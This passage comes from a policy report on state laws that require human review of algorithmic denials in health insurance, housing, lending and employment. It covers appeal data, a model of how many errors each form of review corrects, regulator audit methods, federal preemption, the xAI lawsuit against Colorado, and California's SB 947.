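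The working conditions probably explain much of the difference from the experiments. The social workers were doing their own jobs, discussed cases as a team and had information the algorithm did not use. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in older research. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer.

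That doesn't explain every bad result, since the Pakistani physicians were experts too. But a law is more likely to work if it gives reviewers evidence that the software lacked and enough time to discuss hard cases. An insurance doctor who sees only the software's summary doesn't have that evidence or time.

### How often people appeal and win

Review on request can catch an error only if someone asks for it. The best recent figures on how often people ask come from two analyses of federal data by KFF, a health policy research organisation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment in private Medicare plans. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment already given, under plans people buy on the federal website HealthCare.gov.

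| | Medicare Advantage, before treatment | HealthCare.gov plans, after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in 2024 | 4.1 million, in full or in part | About 85 million, in-network |
| Share appealed | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Appeals in which the insurer changed its decision | 80.7%, in full or in part | About a third |

These figures include denials that involved no software. Patients also had little reason to appeal many of the HealthCare.gov denials. About a quarter of the stated reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. But many people also do not know their appeal rights. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

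In the Medicare figures, insurers reversed four in five of the denials that were appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower, because patients and their doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and 100 of them are wrong. If 40 people with wrong denials appeal and win, and 10 people with correct denials appeal and lose, the insurer has reversed 80% of the appealed denials, although only 10% of all its denials were wrong.

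The Medicare data don't show the true error rate, because nobody appealed 88.5% of the denials. Insurers changed about 9% of all denials on appeal. Assuming every changed decision was an error and every upheld one was correct, the overall error rate would be 9% if all the unappealed denials were right and 98% if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range would require more than the appeal figures.

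A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The patient still waited for care, but the solution might be to improve the request form rather than the review. An upheld denial also does not prove that the insurer was right, since the insurer decides these appeals itself.

Reversal rates also vary widely between companies. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser reversed 51.0% of appealed denials and Centene reversed 95.5%. Centene may make worse first decisions, or it may be more generous on appeal. A regulator who punished high reversal rates could encourage insurers to reject more appeals.

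### A simple model of how many errors each form corrects

A drafter can compare a mandatory human decision with review on request by estimating how many errors each would correct. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *N* is the number of adverse decisions the software would make.
- *e* is the share of those decisions that are wrong.
- *a* is the share of wronged people who ask for a review.
- *r* is the chance that a requested review corrects the error.
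- *d* is the chance that a mandatory reviewer detects an error and corrects it.

Review on request corrects *N × e × a × r* errors. A mandatory human decision corrects *N × e × d*.

Suppose an insurer's software would issue 10,000 denials, 1,000 of them wrong. If 1% of the people wrongly denied ask for a review and half of those reviews succeed, review on request corrects five errors. If reviewers must check every denial and they catch 30% of the errors, they correct 300.

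All of these numbers are assumptions. The 30% figure is at least plausible, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment correctly rated between 20% and 46% of images when the suggestion was wrong. But reading mammograms is a different task from reviewing denials, so a real insurer's figure could be well outside that range.

The mandatory rule corrects more errors whenever *d* is greater than *a × r*. The number of decisions and the error rate affect both forms equally, so they do not change which one comes out ahead. This table keeps the 50% success rate and changes how many wronged people ask:

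| Wronged people who ask (*a*) | Errors corrected on request | Detection rate (*d*) at which a mandatory decision corrects as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 50 | 5% |
| 30% | 150 | 15% |
| 60% | 300 | 30% |
| 90% | 450 | 45% |

If mandatory reviewers detect 30% of errors, review on request does better only when more than 60% of wronged people ask for it. That many might ask if most people had a lawyer or a housing group to help them, but few do. If wronged patients appealed and won at the Medicare Advantage rates of 11.5% and 80.7%, review on request would correct about 93 in every 1,000 errors. Mandatory reviewers would then need to detect just over 9% of errors to correct more. Wronged patients probably appeal more often than other patients, so the real threshold may be higher.

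Mandatory review can also correct fewer errors than review on request if reviewers miss most of them. If reviewers worked as fast as Cigna's doctors reportedly did and caught one error in a thousand, mandatory review would correct one of the 1,000 errors, while review on request would correct five. In theory, mandatory review corrects many more errors than review on request, but only if reviewers read the files.

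Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as software improves, because someone who sees one mistake in a thousand files may stop looking for them. In an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters working with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance.

The model unrealistically treats all errors as equally visible. Mary Louis's rental references were not part of her score, and a reviewer in a mandatory review could have read everything the landlord held without seeing them. If 400 of the 1,000 errors come from missing evidence, a reviewer who detects 30% of the rest corrects 180 errors rather than 300. An applicant who requests a review can supply the missing evidence. Mandatory review would therefore work better if the reviewer had to ask the applicant for evidence before refusing.

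Reviewers can also introduce errors. In the example, 9,000 of the 10,000 denials are correct. If the mandatory reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of these, they create 450 wrong approvals while correcting 300 wrong denials. A legislature may still prefer that result, because an unnecessary scan usually does less harm than a missed cancer. But for decisions such as bail, where errors in both directions are serious, a reviewer with poor judgment can make outcomes worse, as most of the judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did.

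An insurer that reviews 10,000 files at ten minutes each needs nearly 1,700 hours of staff time. If it hires too few reviewers, they will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. Reviewing files only on request takes far less time, so each case can get more attention.

A state can require human review and also give people the right to request another. If the mandatory reviewers correct 300 of 1,000 errors, 700 wronged people remain. If 10% of them request a review and half of those succeed, the second review corrects another 35 errors. The real number might be lower, because the remaining errors may be harder to find, or higher if many of them involve missing evidence that the person can provide.

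### What a regulator could measure

Using this model to judge a real insurer or landlord requires knowing how many errors their reviewers catch, and few laws make anyone find out. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing, and a state regulator could do the same.

The easiest measure to collect is time per case, which the deployer's own system can record. It works best for identifying reviews that were too short to be genuine. A doctor who decides in one second has not read the file, but one who takes ten minutes may have spent nine of them on something else, or may have looked only for reasons to support the denial. Averages can also hide files that were never read. If a reviewer spends no time on 90 files and 50 minutes on each of the other ten, the average is still five minutes.

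Override rates are also easy to collect, but unless they are close to zero, they show little about whether reviewers catch errors. Angelova and colleagues found that the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but the best judges were right more often. If 2% of the software's denials are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 2% of them, while a careless reviewer who overrides 20% at random looks much more independent.

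Some of the policies Green examined treat reviewers' very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really deciding. The agreement rate is a reasonable warning sign but a poor target, because reviewers can meet a target by reversing decisions at random. A regulator would learn more by having independent experts judge whether samples of both overrides and agreements were correct.

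To measure directly how well reviewers catch errors, the regulator or an auditor can add test files in which the software recommends a clearly wrong denial, and count how many the reviewers catch. These files should describe invented people, so that nobody loses care or housing if a reviewer misses the mistake.

A test of reviewers needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 15 of 50, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The planted errors also have to be rare. Errors made up half the cases for the affected physicians in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the later mammograms in the radiologists' experiment. An insurance reviewer who saw errors that often would soon become suspicious and perform better or worse than usual. Spreading the test files over several months would make the result more realistic.

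Even a good test covers only the mistakes its designers thought of. If an auditor in Michigan had tested reviewers by planting files with misspelled names, the reviewers could have scored very well while all of them missed the averaged wages.

A regulator can find unexpected mistakes by having a random sample of denials decided again. The sample includes denials that nobody appealed, which appeal data would miss. Qualified people decide each case from the file, without knowing what the software recommended or what the first reviewer decided. If they would have approved 30 of 300 denials, the company's error rate for denials after human review is probably between 7% and 14%.

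Experts disagree with each other, which makes errors hard to count. If two independent doctors reach different answers on 8% of the same files, some of that 10% reflects ordinary disagreement rather than error. Having two people decide each sampled file separately would show how much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a related problem: people may not agree on the correct outcome in hiring, which makes it hard to prove that automation bias changed it.

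A prediction may never be proved right or wrong. A landlord who refuses a tenant never learns whether that tenant would have paid the rent, just as a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes only because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, and few landlords or insurers assign reviewers that way. Without such assignment, deciding a case again can show whether the refusal was reasonable on the evidence, but not whether the prediction was right.

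The second reader may also repeat the first one's mistake if both see the same incomplete file. The regulator should contact the people concerned in at least part of the sample and ask what their files left out.

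## Enforcement and the limits set by federal law

Tenants or patients who are turned down can rarely find out whether anyone reviewed their case, so these laws depend on officials who can demand a company's records. Colorado has assigned enforcement to one office, which has very little money for it. Insurance regulators have stronger powers, but federal law keeps them from regulating most employer health plans.

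### Who can enforce each kind of law

| Law | Who enforces it | What they can do | Can the affected person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 law | The Attorney General | Seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation | No |
| Health insurance laws | Insurance and health plan regulators | Examine files, collect denial figures, fine insurers | Rarely; patients usually appeal or sue over the policy |
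| California's privacy regulations | The California Privacy Protection Agency and the Attorney General | Audit businesses and fine them about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | No |
| Virginia's and Minnesota's privacy acts | Each state's Attorney General | Seek penalties of up to $7,500 per violation | No |
| Agency oversight duties | Courts, auditors and federal funders | Order changes, publish failures, sometimes award damages | Mostly through constitutional claims |

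Insurance regulators are in the best position to catch a fake human review because they license insurers and can examine claim files without waiting for a complaint. In California, a health plan that wilfully violates SB 1120 commits a crime, because the bill amended a statute under which wilful violations were already crimes.

Privacy regulators can punish a company for ignoring an opt-out, but of the privacy laws in the table, only California's sets any standard for a human reviewer. Virginia must give a company 30 days to fix a problem before suing. A similar requirement in Minnesota expired in January 2026.

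People usually have to sue to enforce a government agency's duties. A federal judge can order state officials to stop an unconstitutional practice, as happened with Idaho's Medicaid budgets, but states are generally immune from damages in federal court. Michigan's claimants won their settlement in state court. Both cases relied on due process, so the lack of human review would have helped the plaintiffs only as evidence that the procedure was unfair.

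Commentary on the state laws describes no case in which a regulator penalised a company for skipping or faking a human review. Several of the laws are too new to have produced one, and insurance examinations are often confidential, so a case may have gone unreported. The closest example is the US Department of Labor's 2015 finding that Michigan had accused people of fraud without having staff assess their intent.

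Patients, not regulators, brought the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth rest on the wording of its policies, so a state could require insurers to promise in every policy that a clinician will make the decision. Patients could then sue for breach of contract if software made it instead.

### Colorado's penalties, cure period and budget

Colorado's 2026 law makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection act. The maximum penalty under that act is $20,000 per violation, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges the law's predecessor. Each affected consumer counts as a separate violation, so a landlord who ignored 50 requests for review could owe up to $1 million.

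Before suing, the Attorney General must notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the violation, if the office thinks a fix is possible. The office can skip this step if it can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

A cure period works well for a badly worded notice, which a company can correct for later applicants, but poorly for a review that was never held. Suppose an applicant asks a landlord for a review on 1 March and has heard nothing by 15 April, when the 45-day deadline passes. If the Attorney General sends a notice on 1 May, the landlord has until 30 June to hold the review. A landlord who does so owes no penalty, although the apartment has probably gone to someone else. A drafter could deny the cure period to companies that ignore a request for review.

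The cure period ends on 1 January 2030. The Attorney General's duty to report annually on enforcement ends the same day, because the legislature put it in the same subsection. From January 2028, the report must give the numbers of lawsuits filed and completed, cure periods offered, and cure periods that companies failed to meet. Legislators will still need those figures after 2030 to see whether companies behave differently without a cure period.

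The budget may limit enforcement more than any of these rules do. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week. The law covers every landlord, lender and employer in the state that uses covered software. The department has other consumer protection staff, but it will probably still have to choose a few large cases.

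An applicant cannot sue over a missing review, because the law creates no new private right of action. Existing claims survive, so someone in Mary Louis's position could still sue for discrimination, and complying with the 2026 law is no defence to such claims. The law also addresses disputes like the one between the landlord and SafeRent, who each blamed the other. In a discrimination case, the court must divide fault between the deployer and the developer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises businesses to check existing vendor contracts for clauses that this rule will cancel.

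Businesses reasonably fear private lawsuits, since a small landlord could face a large claim over a late letter. But two days a week of staff time cannot replace those lawsuits. A state could let applicants sue only for an order requiring the review and for their legal costs. That would give lawyers a reason to take clear cases without exposing companies to large damages for paperwork errors.

### Records that distinguish a review from a signature

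Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision. The statute's examples are software version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes made to reduce problems. These help an investigator reconstruct what the software did, but they contain nothing about the reviewer. Other states' statutes should list the reviewer's records, as Colorado's draft rules did.

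A signature proves only that someone with the right login approved the result. Better evidence is something the reviewer could not easily have produced without reading the file:

| Record | What it helps to prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of the documents opened, which staff cannot edit | The reviewer had the evidence on screen before deciding | A document can stay open unread |
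| A judgment that the reviewer entered before seeing the score | The reviewer formed a view without the software | Staff may enter the same answer every time |
| A reason that cites a fact missing from the software's output | Someone looked beyond the output | A language model can write such a reason from the file |
| A message asking the person for missing evidence | The reviewer noticed a gap | Software can send the same message to everyone |
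| Staff rotas and payroll | The most time reviewers could have spent on each case | An average hides cases that nobody read |

An investigator should check these records against each other. If a reviewer's written reason discusses a previous landlord's reference, but the log shows that nobody opened the reference, either the log is incomplete or the reviewer did not base the reason on the evidence. In Hyon Pak's case in Michigan, only the system's log contradicted the employee's sworn statement.

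Payroll records are useful because the company keeps them for other purposes and would find it hard to falsify them for a review. Suppose three reviewers each work 35 hours a week and together sign 6,300 denials in that week. Even if they took no breaks and did no other work, they had an average of one minute per case. A regulator can do this calculation without special logging, and could reserve closer examination for companies with implausible results.

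The company should have to produce records for every decision in a period, or for a sample that the regulator chooses. Otherwise it can hand over its 20 most careful reviews. The law should also presume that no review took place if the company has no record of one. Colorado's rules already take this approach to material influence.

### Self-funded employer plans

Federal law limits the health insurance statutes more than any other human-review laws. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs benefits that private employers provide, and it overrides state laws that relate to those benefits, except laws that regulate insurance. A state can therefore regulate a policy that an employer buys from an insurer, but it cannot treat an employer that pays workers' medical bills from its own funds as an insurer, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990).

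Most covered workers belong to plans of this second kind, known as self-funded plans. KFF's 2024 survey of employers put the share at 63% overall, with 79% at large firms and 20% at small ones. A state's clinician requirement therefore protects at most about 37% of workers with employer coverage.

Workers often cannot tell whether their insurer or their employer pays their health claims. Suppose two neighbours in Fresno carry cards from the same insurer, and the same software recommends denying each of them the same scan. One works for a bakery that buys insurance, and the other for a national retailer that pays its own claims and hires the insurer only to process them. SB 1120 requires a clinician to decide the bakery worker's case but generally does not apply to the retail worker's.

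A state would have difficulty getting around this limit by regulating the company that processes the claims, because choosing who decides claims is a central part of running a plan. States also cannot easily collect figures on denials. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court held that ERISA overrode a Vermont law requiring self-funded plans to report claims data. State reports on denials will therefore leave out many that workers receive.

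Federal rules do give members of these plans a form of review on request. Under the Department of Labor's claims regulation, whoever decides a health plan appeal cannot have made the first decision, be a subordinate of the person who did, or defer to that decision. If the denial involved medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training. These independence requirements are stricter than those in California's privacy regulations. But they help only workers who appeal, and the regulation does not require that a clinician make the first decision to deny a claim.

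Employers and states can close part of the gap. An employer can write a clinician requirement into its plan and its contract with the claims processor. ERISA lets members sue for benefits under the terms of the plan, though generally not for harm from a wrongful denial. A state can also impose a clinician requirement on the plans it runs for its own employees, because ERISA does not cover government plans.

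### Medicare Advantage

Federal standards also override state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, except for laws on licensing and solvency. SB 1120 and similar laws therefore do not govern these plans' denials.

Federal rules do require human review for patients in these plans. Since January 2024, federal regulations have required plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual, including the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

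The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how these rules apply to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end coverage because of that prediction alone. UnitedHealth's patients alleged something close to this prohibited practice.

On paper, Medicare Advantage patients have protection similar to what California offers. The main difference is that a state commissioner who suspects reviewers of signing off too quickly cannot investigate, so patients have to rely on appeals and federal audits.

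### Credit reports and national banks

Federal law leaves states more room to regulate credit and housing, but the extent is disputed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars states from adding requirements on certain subjects it already regulates, including the duties of a business that takes adverse action based on a consumer report, such as a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a tenant-screening report.

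A landlord could argue that a state human-review rule creates that kind of duty. The state could reply that the federal provision covers notices and disclosures, not reconsideration of a refusal. The state has the better argument, because the federal act contains no reconsideration procedure that a state could interfere with. Colorado's rules on what a refusal notice must contain are easier to challenge.

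In October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, published an interpretation under which federal law broadly preempts state credit reporting laws. It replaced a 2022 interpretation that left states more room to regulate. Courts do not have to follow either interpretation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, however, leaves in place state laws that give applicants more protection.

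National banks can also disregard a state consumer finance law that "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to decide whether a state law does so by comparing it with the laws in the Court's earlier cases. Federal banking rules also exempt national banks from state limits on processing and originating mortgages.

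A bank would find it hard to show that Colorado's right to human review significantly interferes with lending, since the bank can decline a review that is not commercially reasonable. But the Attorney General could struggle to investigate a national bank, because under *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009) a state can sue to enforce a valid state law but cannot demand the bank's records outside a lawsuit. The state would have to sue before seeing the logs that show whether reviewers read the files.

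In October 2026, business groups asked Colorado's Attorney General to revisit the draft rules and raised possible conflicts with existing laws, Law360 reported. A clause that exempts a company only where federal law forbids compliance would address true conflicts. Colorado has such a clause for disclosures, and a similar one for reviews would do little harm.

### What xAI's lawsuit challenges

xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 act in April 2026, a month before its repeal. The company brought six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. Its main complaint was that the act's duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" would force xAI to change what its Grok model says. It also objected that the act was vague and regulated business outside Colorado.

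xAI's suit does not challenge the duty to have a person reconsider an automated refusal. Colorado imposed that duty on deployers, and xAI told the court that it is not a deployer and that "only the provisions governing 'developers' are at issue".

The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

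Unlike xAI, the government also challenges what the act required of deployers. It argues in its complaint that the act "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI". But this argument concerns the duty to monitor and correct disparities, which the 2026 law dropped. A right to review that every refused applicant can use, whatever their race or sex, does not raise the same problem.

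The lawsuit still has a large practical effect on review, because on 27 April the court granted a joint request to pause enforcement. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session. The Attorney General cannot even start investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

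The order does not limit this protection to xAI, so it appears to cover every landlord and lender in Colorado. Read literally, it also permanently protects them from penalties for violations during the pause. The duty itself would still apply from 1 January 2027. But if the court ruled on 1 March, a lender that had ignored every request for review since January would face no penalty for those it ignored up to 15 March, even if Colorado won.

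The parties agreed to the pause, so it doesn't indicate that the court thinks the law is unconstitutional. xAI has 28 days from final adoption of the rules to request the injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. If that period began when the department adopted the rules on 19 November, it ends on 17 December. No such request had appeared on the docket as of 16 November.

xAI could amend its complaint to argue that the 2026 law's disclosure duties for developers are compelled speech. If a court blocked those duties, deployers would still have to offer human review, but a reviewer might not have enough information about a score to question it. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring deployers to obtain the information from vendors by contract.

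### The executive order and bills in Congress

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name. It also created the AI Litigation Task Force, which the Justice Department uses to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the department's intervention in Colorado as consistent with the order's policy.

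An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue states, but it cannot cancel a state law. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026, which asks Congress for uniform national rules, cannot cancel one either. The administration has also been slow to adjust to changes in state law. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's rule on algorithmic discrimination after its repeal.

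The Justice Department has backed xAI in a second case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A district judge refused to block the ban, but a federal appeals court paused it on 2 October while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It therefore offers little guidance for human-review laws, which mostly regulate how companies make decisions rather than what images or words their software can produce.

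Congress could override state laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft, called the Great American AI Act, drew opposition from House Democrats within hours.

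The draft federal bill would override state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A rule that a landlord must reconsider a refusal would probably survive because it concerns the use of software, but Colorado's duties on developers might be overridden. Much would depend on how the final bill defines AI development, because a company could argue that a review requirement affects how developers must design their products.

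Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, and bills not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the elections but thinks they could bring a federal standard. If that standard set only a minimum, states could keep stronger review rights, but a maximum would override them.

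### Which duties are most exposed

| Human-review duty | Federal limits that bind now | What current lawsuits and proposals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of a state's own agencies | Few; federal benefit programmes already require some human decisions | Little |
| Clinician decisions under policies that insurers sell | Few | Some risk if Congress expressly includes insurance |
| Clinician decisions in private employers' self-funded plans and Medicare Advantage | State law generally does not apply | Nothing more to lose |
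| Review of housing refusals in Colorado | Enforcement pause; disputed preemption under credit reporting law | Some risk from a broad federal ban on state AI laws |
| Review of national banks' lending decisions in Colorado | The same, plus banking law and limits on investigation | The same |
| Developers' duty in Colorado to supply information for reviews | Enforcement pause | High risk from an amended xAI complaint or the June draft |

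A state's control over its own agencies is the safest of these powers from federal override. The December 2025 order directed officials not to propose overriding state laws on government use of AI, and Congress has limited power to tell states how to run their own offices.

The clinician laws are also fairly safe from federal preemption where they apply. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically concerns insurance. A three-year freeze on state AI laws might therefore leave SB 1120 in force unless Congress mentioned insurance in the freeze.

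Colorado's right to review is more vulnerable to federal challenge, mainly because it is part of a broad AI law that has already been the subject of a federal lawsuit. The right is most vulnerable when applied to lending by national banks, where a court could find it invalid or the state could fail to get the evidence to enforce it. Review of housing refusals is safer because most landlords have no comparable federal regulator.

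Drafters can also make a state law much harder to challenge on federal grounds by regulating the decision without mentioning the technology. Arizona's law on medical denials never mentions AI, so a federal ban on state AI laws would be hard to apply to it. Michigan's rule on "computer-identified" discrepancies is nearly as broad.

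## Human review in existing workplace laws and bills

As of December 2026, the main state rules requiring human review of decisions about workers have not taken effect. Colorado's 2026 law and California's privacy regulations start on 1 January 2027, and SB 947, a California law on discipline and dismissal, starts on 1 July 2027. The three cover different decisions and different workers.

One delivery company put AI cameras in its vans to assess drivers' safety. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some wrongly lost a bonus, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). If such a driver loses a bonus in March 2027 and their job that August, both because of the camera's safety score, what they can demand depends on the state and on whether the company treats them as an employee.

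### Employees and applicants in Colorado

Colorado's older privacy act largely leaves out employees and job applicants, as the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out. The 2026 law counts both as consumers, so they get the same notice, explanation and right to request human review as a rejected rental applicant. They can also correct errors in the data the employer used.

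The law covers decisions that deny or end a job, or that materially reduce pay. A Colorado driver could ask for a review of both the lost bonus and the dismissal. A written warning is less likely to be covered, because it changes neither the job nor the pay. If three warnings lead to dismissal, the driver may have no right to a review until the third warning, when the first two incidents are months old.

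Colorado's law excludes "routine scheduling" and "workflow management" unless they materially influence pay or access to work. It does not cover software that moves a shift from Tuesday to Wednesday, but it probably covers software that cuts someone's week from 35 hours to 15, since that more than halves their pay.

The law's broad exemptions for insurers and health organisations do not apply to employment. A nurse dismissed by a Denver hospital can therefore request a review, and so can an insurance company's claims staff.

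The right to correct data excludes scores and opinions, as it does for tenants. It also excludes "protected evaluations", a term the statute does not define. The right presumably does not cover a manager's written assessment.

The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) explains how the August draft of Colorado's rules would have applied to employers. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. If the candidate asked, the employer would also have had to name the schools and former employers that supplied data about them. The firm thought dismissals could trigger the draft's presumption that human review is commercially reasonable. That seems right for someone who cannot pay the rent without the job, though an employer could argue that a dismissal is reversible because it could rehire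 the person.

The draft's rule on suspending adverse outcomes "where possible" suits dismissals better than rental refusals, because an employer can usually keep someone on the payroll for a few more weeks. Without a suspension, the driver could go 45 days without wages while waiting for a review.

Many employers are not ready for these requirements. Staney, who writes for recruiters, says most hiring teams have never written down what their human review consists of.

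### California's privacy regulations at work

California's privacy regulations cover hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal, pay and the allocation of work. They also cover independent contractors, whom Colorado probably leaves out. But they apply only to businesses above the privacy act's size thresholds, and only where software substantially replaces human decision-making.

A covered employer must normally let workers either opt out or appeal to a person. Two exceptions remove that duty from the most common decisions:

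- **Hiring.** The employer uses the software solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job.
- **Allocating work or pay.** The employer uses the software solely for that purpose.

In both cases, the software must also work for the employer's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. A camera that counts other people's driving against the driver arguably does not work, so the driver could argue that the exception does not cover the lost bonus. This would be hard to prove because the company holds any test results.

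Neither exception covers promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal. The driver could therefore contest the dismissal if the software effectively made the decision and the company had chosen to offer appeals. If the company offered an opt-out instead, the driver would have had to use it before the dismissal.

The hiring exception matters most because an employer may reject hundreds of applicants for every employee it dismisses. Applicants can ask how the software processed their data even if no person opened their application, but they cannot make anyone read it if the exception applies.

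### SB 7 and the 2025 veto

In 2025 California's legislature passed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which was written specifically for the workplace. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. Deactivation usually means closing a gig worker's account.

If an employer relied "primarily" on the software's output, a human reviewer would have had to review that output and then gather "other information that is relevant to the decision, if any", according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). That information could include personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. The words "if any" allowed for a reviewer finding no other evidence, but the bill did not specify whether the employer could then dismiss the worker based on the score.

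Much of the rest of SB 7 concerned notice. Employers would have had to tell workers about a system 30 days before first using it, keep a list of all their systems and inform job applicants. The bill would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input to software that makes decisions about workers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that unregulated systems can harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even "the most innocuous tools", and he thought the limit on customer ratings could stop employers from rewarding good staff. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that he also thought the bill duplicated existing regulation. CalChamber (2025), which had opposed SB 7, said business leaders were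 ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

Neither of Newsom's examples concerned the clauses on human review. McNerney could therefore keep those clauses and drop much of what the governor disliked.

### What SB 947 requires

In February 2026, McNerney introduced SB 947, which left out the advance notices. It passed the Assembly 53–14 and the Senate 28–10, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarises it as a ban on relying on AI to fire someone, but the final text is narrower.

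The duty to review changed several times. An April analysis from the California Legislature describes a much stronger version than the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces:

| Version | When a person must get involved | What the person must do | Covers deactivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | The employer relies primarily on the output | Review the output and any other relevant information | Yes |
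| SB 947 in April 2026 | The employer uses the output to assist the decision | Investigate independently | Yes |
| SB 947 in June 2026 | The employer relies primarily on the output | Investigate independently | Yes |
| SB 947 as enacted | The employer relies primarily on the output | Corroborate the decision from the software's own data or other information | No |

The most damaging change is the "or" in the final version, which lets the reviewer corroborate the decision using only the data "collected or used to produce" the output. In the driver's case, that data might be the video, which would show the other car cutting in, or a log that records only "hard braking" at a certain time. A reviewer who reads the log will find that it matches the score and can reasonably claim to have corroborated it. Michigan's investigators did much the same when they checked fraud accusations against averaged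 wages.

In an important improvement on SB 7, SB 947 bars the employer from using the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer can therefore exclude the output but cannot veto the dismissal, since the employer may have other grounds.

However, the statute requires only "a human" and does not require training, time or independence, so a supervisor who wants the driver removed can provide the corroboration.

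The employer must give the worker a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name a contact. On request, the employer must also describe the worker's own data. The June version would have given workers much more information, including the software's output, the corroborating evidence and the vendor's name. Under the final law, the driver learns that a person corroborated the camera's output but not why, and has no right to have the decision reconsidered.

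Several workers and decisions fall outside the law:

- It covers employees but not independent contractors.
- It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, pay or scheduling, so the lost bonus counts only if it was a punishment.
- It does not apply where a union agreement explicitly waives it and protects workers from algorithmic management.
- It exempts some uses of software that federal aircraft and defence work requires.

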